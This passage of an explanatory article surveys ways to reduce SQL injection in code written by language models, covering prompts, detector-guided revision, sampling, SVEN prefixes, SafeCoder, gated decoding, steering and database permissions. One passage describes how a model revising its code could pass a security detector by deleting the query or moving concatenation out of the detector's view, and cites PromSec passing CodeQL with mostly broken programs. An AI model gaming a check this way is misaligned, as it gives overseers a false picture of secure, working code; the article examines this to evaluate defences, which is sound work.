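With each of these prompts, CodeQL no longer found any SQL injection in the code of four of the models. The results for GPT-5 are less clear. The general rules named other flaws, such as cross-site scripting, but not SQL injection, so a general reminder about security was evidently enough for the four models. But the paper doesn't report how many programs contained the flaw without the prompts. Each model also wrote only 40 programs for the SQL task with each prompt, and finding no flaws in 40 programs is consistent with a flaw rate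 of up to 7%.

For other flaws, the same prompt could reduce flaws in one model's code and increase them in another's. After seeing the insecure code, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 wrote 14% fewer flawed JavaScript programs, but Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 11% more and OpenAI's o4-mini 26% more. Some of the added security steps had flaws of their own. For instance, models checked input with search patterns so slow that an attacker could use them to stall the server.

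Security prompts can also cause code to fail more functional tests. GPT-5's Python programs passed 96% of their functional tests without a security prompt and 83% with the general rules. But GPT-4.1's Java programs did slightly better with the rules (96%) than without them (93%).

A security prompt does little for models that only continue text, without training in following instructions. The older code model that He and Vechev tested became no safer when its prompt included the comment "The following code is secure". *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* reports a similar test with StarCoder2, in which a security comment cut the share of working programs from 73% to 20%, because the model often wrote only more comments. In the SQL tasks, the analysers flagged none of its distinct programs, but only about one program in ten worked. By contrast, the three coding agents that Sun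 and colleagues tested all improved after a single sentence about security.

In a smaller experiment, Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues told three models which libraries or functions to use, instead of making a general request. This lowered the total severity of the flaws by 70% to 73% in Python, but in Java the effect ranged from a 37% reduction to a 12% increase. The models' own instructions worked at least as well in most cases. There are no separate figures for SQL.

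For a search function, the instruction "use parameterised queries" is incomplete because a placeholder can't supply the name of a sort column. A better instruction would be "Pass every value as a parameter, and take table and column names only from a fixed list."

### Having the model revise its code

A model can also review its code after writing it. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) gave five open-weight code models 1,404 requests in eight programming languages. A static detector checked each answer, and the model then revised its code using the detector's findings. The team repeated this for three rounds.

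| | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure answers, average of five models | 29.3% | 23.3% | 21.6% | 20.6% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. In later rounds, the models fixed fewer flaws and added new ones to 1% or 2% of the programs. Datta and colleagues therefore recommend one round for every program and further rounds only for those that still have a flaw.

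SQL injection was about as common as other flaws in the first answers. Judging by the percentages, 61 of the requests concerned SQL injection, and the detector rated 26% to 38% of the answers to them as insecure, depending on the model. These rates are much higher than the 3.6% from exploit tests of newer models, partly because incomplete answers counted as insecure. The paper doesn't give the SQL injection rate after revision.

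The same detector produced the feedback and checked the result, and nobody tested whether the revised programs worked. A model could therefore pass by deleting the query, or by moving the concatenation to a line where the detector's pattern no longer matched it.

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem in PromSec, which repairs code and rewrites the prompt until an analyser finds no more flaws. CodeQL passed 98.5% of PromSec's programs, but 60% of the programs didn't work.

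Without a detector, the model has to find the flaw itself. In Blain and Noiseux's test, models recognised 79% of their own flawed programs as vulnerable. If a model caught 79% of its SQL injection flaws and repaired each one it caught without adding new ones, a flaw rate of 3% would fall to about 0.6%. This is only a rough estimate, because the test mainly covered other kinds of flaw.

### Keeping a version that passes an attack

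Another option is to generate several versions and keep one that passes both the functional tests and an exploit test. If each version has a probability *s* of being both working and safe, the chance that at least one of *k* versions qualifies is:

```
1 − (1 − s)^k
```

Suppose the unsafe form leads by 3. If all the programs work, the chance of finding a safe one among ten is:

| Temperature | Chance that one version is safe | Chance that at least one of ten is safe |
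|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 72% |

When you generate ten versions of a program and use a test to choose one, a higher temperature can help even though most of the versions still contain the flaw. At a low temperature, the ten versions are nearly identical, so there is little to choose between.

This benefit depends on what the test covers. Suppose an exploit test attacks the search term but not the sort column. At a low temperature, the model pastes in the search term every time, so the test rejects all ten versions and the programmer learns there is a problem. At a high temperature, 40% of the versions paste in the search term, 40% are safe, and 20% handle the search term safely but paste in the sort column. The test rejects only the first group, so a third of the versions that pass are vulnerable, and the test doesn't alert the programmer to their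 flaw.

None of these studies measured selection by exploit test directly, but some benchmarks report how often at least one of ten programs works and is secure. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* gives such results for CWEval, with and without a security comment in the prompt:

| Model | One program: no comment | One program: with comment | Any of ten: no comment | Any of ten: with comment |
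|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 19% | 13% | 39% | 51% |
| Mistral | 17% | 12% | 36% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 14% | 13% | 31% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 17% | 17% | 37% | 41% |

With the comment, CodeLlama and Mistral were less likely to write a usable program on a single try but more likely to write at least one in ten tries. A prompt that makes the first answer worse can therefore still help someone who generates several programs and has a reliable way to test them.

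### Training a model to prefer the safe query

Companies and researchers who can train a model have stronger methods. An early one is SVEN, which He and Vechev introduced in 2023. It leaves the model unchanged and learns a prefix, a short series of vectors that the software places before every prompt. The vectors have the same form as the model's internal states, so they influence everything the model writes. SVEN trains one prefix for secure code and another for insecure code, and researchers can use the second to test a model's weak points.

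The training data are pairs of programs from before and after a security fix. Three penalties shape the prefixes:

- In the code that the fix changed, each prefix incurs a penalty for giving a low probability to tokens of its own kind.
- A second penalty for the same code compares the two prefixes. For a token from the secure version, it is −ln(*a*/(*a* + *b*)), where *a* is the token's probability with the secure prefix and *b* its probability with the insecure one.
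- In the unchanged code, the prefixes incur a penalty if they alter the model's original probabilities. This protects its ability to write working programs.

Suppose the question mark after `LIKE` has a probability of 60% with the secure prefix and 20% with the insecure one. The second penalty is then −ln(0.6/0.8), or 0.29. If training moves the probabilities to 95% and 5%, the penalty falls to 0.05. With the secure prefix, the safe form's lead rises from 0.4 to 2.9, and the flaw rate at temperature 1 therefore drops from 40% to 5%.

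In He and Vechev's tests, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs written by CodeGen 2.7B, an older code model, from 59% to 92%. With the prefix, the model wrote safe queries nearly every time in both SQL tasks. All the model's programs were still safe when He and Vechev varied the wording and surrounding code of one SQL task.

The prefix adds only about 0.1% to the size of the model, and training it took less than three hours. The model wrote working code slightly less often with the prefix, solving 11.7% of a standard set of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 14.0% without it. Security improved much less for flaws missing from the training data. In one set of 13 such flaws, the share of secure programs rose from 49% to 57%.

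Later methods change the model itself. SafeCoder, by He, Vechev and two colleagues, adds examples of secure code to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. DeepGuard and a prompt-tuning method by Lee and colleagues also train with secure code, in different ways.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues trained four of their models on 54 secure examples for each programming language. The training eliminated all SQL injection findings and lowered the total severity of flaws by 76% to 83%, more than any of their prompts did. But the examples were solutions to the same ten tasks that the team used for testing, so the models may have learned the answers rather than a general habit of writing secure code.

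### Intervening at individual tokens

Some methods act while the model is writing. The one in *CoGate* runs a small model trained on secure code, called the expert, alongside a larger one. At each step, the expert proposes a token. CoSec+, the older method on which this one builds, accepts the proposal if:

```
large model's probability / expert's probability > 0.3
```

Otherwise, the large model picks the token. This rule prevents the expert from adding tokens to which the large model gives a very low probability, but it also makes a proposal easier to accept when the expert's own probability for it is low. If the expert gives a token 90% and the large model gives it 20%, the ratio is 0.22 and the rule rejects the token. If the expert gives it only 1% and the large model gives it 0.5%, the ratio is 0.5 and the rule accepts it.

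The newer method adds a gate that blocks the expert's predictions when they are uncertain. In one version, the gate opens only if the probability of the expert's most likely token exceeds a set threshold, and thresholds between 50% and 70% worked best with StarCoder 7B. Another version uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the expert's probabilities are across all tokens.

Suppose the expert gives the question mark after `LIKE` a probability of 99%. If the large model gives it 40%, the ratio is 0.40, so the rule accepts the question mark and the flaw rate falls from 60% to about 1%. If the large model gives it only 5%, the rule rejects it and the flaw rate stays at about 95%. The method should therefore help most when the large model gives the safe and unsafe queries similar probabilities, and hardly at all when it gives the unsafe query a much higher one. There are no separate results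 for SQL to confirm this.

*CoGate* reports results for six open-weight models on CWEval. With the entropy gate at a temperature of 0.6, the chance that at least one of ten programs worked and was secure rose from 32% to 40% on average. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B improved the most, from 41% to 57%. In another test, however, the smallest model's share of secure programs fell from 41% to 38%.

In the temperature study, the gated method improved on the unmodified models by an average of 6 points at a temperature of 0.4 and 9 points at 1.0. At 1.0, the older method was no better than the unmodified model for three of the six models. A high temperature flattens the expert's probabilities too, so without a gate, the software accepts more guesses.

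Steering pushes a model toward secure code by adjusting its internal numbers as it writes, and needs no second model. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* adapted the method to secure code in March 2026 from earlier work on other kinds of model behaviour. The researchers showed a model pairs of secure and insecure snippets, labelled A and B, and recorded its internal numbers with each label as the answer. They then averaged the difference between the numbers for secure and insecure answers to get a direction for security, and about 50 pairs were enough. The software adds this direction at one layer, usually the 12th or 13th of about 30.

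In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to write code that stores an order for shares. When the researchers added the direction, the model used question marks as placeholders in the SQL command. When they subtracted it, the model joined the username and share name to the command with plus signs.

Over a whole benchmark, steering modestly raised the secure share of working programs, from an average of 56% to 60% for six models. For Llama 3.1, the share rose by only 0.4 percentage points, which could be chance. In the SQL tasks, the analysers flagged none of the steered Llama's distinct programs, and about eight in ten worked, but there is no SQL result for the unsteered model. Stronger steering produced code that looked more secure but worked less often.

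### Do the gains hold up in other tests?

Most of these results come from the teams that developed the methods. Tessa and colleagues tested SVEN and SafeCoder with changed prompts. When they rewrote the comments in the prompts as a beginner's questions, the share of secure programs fell 9 points from 94% for SVEN and 3 points from 89% for SafeCoder. Reversing the security advice, for example from "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", lowered the share by 13 points for SVEN and 8 points for SafeCoder.

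The reversed advice is a harsh test, because a model that writes insecure code in response is following its instructions. The beginner's questions are more worrying, since many real requests look like them. These results combine many kinds of flaw, so they don't contradict SVEN's perfect score on the reworded SQL task.

The team also tested function and security on 67 tasks. CodeQL passed about 65% of the programs from each method, but only 6% of SVEN's and 3% of SafeCoder's both worked and were secure. Many of the programs didn't work at all (46% of SVEN's and 37% of SafeCoder's).

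Those numbers don't show how much the methods reduce the amount of working code, because there are no results for the same models without them. CodeGen, the model behind SVEN, writes many broken programs even without it. The published figures also contain an error. The scores rise to 7% and 10% under a stricter standard, which required programs to pass the tests and every analyser, but a stricter standard can't pass more programs. The exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap between them and CodeQL's 65% is too large for this error to explain.

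A comparison with the original models is available in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, whose authors were promoting their own alternative:

| Model | Working: original | Working: SafeCoder | Working and secure: original | Working and secure: SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 68% | 35% | 42% | 25% |
| Mistral | 73% | 66% | 44% | 49% |

SafeCoder made CodeLlama much less useful, but it improved Mistral's security more than it reduced Mistral's working code. SafeCoder may have been at a disadvantage because it was trained to follow instructions, and the test consisted of unfinished programs.

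### Are these effects larger than that of temperature?

A prompt, a prefix or further training can turn a negative lead into a positive one, which changing the temperature can't do. If such a measure adds 4 to a lead of −1, the flaw rate at a temperature of 1 falls from 73% to 4.7%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would then reduce the rate to 0.25%, whereas without the measure it would raise the rate from 73% to 88%.

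He and Vechev found that a lower temperature made CodeGen clearly more secure with the secure prefix, but had little effect on its average security without a prefix.

The published effects use different scores, so they allow only a rough comparison:

| Change | Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN's prefix, CodeGen 2.7B | flawed share of programs that compile | 41% | 8% |
| Three rounds of revision, five models | insecure share of all answers | 29% | 21% |
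| Steering, six models | flawed share of working programs | 44% | 40% |
| Temperature from 0.8 to 0.1, one model with DeepGuard | flawed share of working programs | 11% | 7% |
| Gated expert, six models | at least one of ten programs works and is secure | 32% | 40% |
| Temperature from 1.0 to 0.8, the same six models without the expert | at least one of ten programs works and is secure | 28% | 32% |

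The last row shows the largest average difference between any two temperatures in that study, which is about half the effect of the gated expert. In IOActive's test of 20 models, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed the average security score by only 0.6 points. Steering had about as small an effect as temperature, while training had a much larger one.

Even simple prompts eliminated every SQL injection finding in four models. Lowering the temperature can be nearly as effective, but only if the model already strongly favours the safe query.

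### Safeguards outside the model

Some safeguards work with any model at any temperature. The most direct is a database library that makes concatenation difficult. Many frameworks let a program describe a search in ordinary code, then generate the SQL with the values as parameters. A model that uses such a library as intended doesn't have to choose between writing a placeholder and concatenating the value. But most of these libraries also accept raw SQL, so a model can still bypass the protection.

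Python's type system can close much of this gap. The type `LiteralString` stands for text that comes only from the program's own source code:

```python
from typing import LiteralString

def run_query(conn, sql: LiteralString, values=()):
    return conn.execute(sql, values).fetchall()
```

If a database function's query parameter is annotated as `LiteralString`, a type checker that supports this type, such as Pyright, reports an error when a program passes the function `f"... LIKE '%{term}%'"` and `term` is an ordinary string. The checker accepts a query that the program assembles from its own fixed fragments, including a sort column from a list annotated as containing `LiteralString` values. Python ignores the annotation at runtime, so the protection works only if the team runs the checker and sends every query through this function.

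That check, or a static analyser such as Bandit, can run automatically before new code enters a project. If the analyser catches a share *c* of the flaws and programmers fix everything it finds, the flaw rate falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *c*). In Firouzi and Ghafari's test, Semgrep detected 54% of the flawed programs, across many kinds of flaw. If *c* is 54%, a flaw rate of 4.7% would fall to 2.2%.

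A project can get better results with a stricter rule, such as banning all formatted strings in SQL commands. This also blocks some safe code, like a query that takes its sort column from a fixed list, so a person has to approve exceptions.

Finally, a database account with few rights limits the damage from flaws that everything else has missed. The product search needs to read three columns of one table. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can give its account exactly that:

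```sql
GRANT SELECT (name, description, price) ON products TO shop_search;
```

If the `shop_search` account has no other rights, it can't read the `users` table, so the `UNION` attack and the attack through the sort column both fail. A command that deletes products fails too. SQLite has no user accounts, but a program can open the database in read-only mode, which prevents changes, and keep passwords in a separate file.

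Restricting the database account doesn't lower the flaw rate, and it can't protect data that the function has to read. In MITRE's item search, the account needs access to the whole table of items, so an attacker could still see other users' items. PostgreSQL can also restrict access to individual rows, but the administrator has to write a rule specifying which rows belong to which user.
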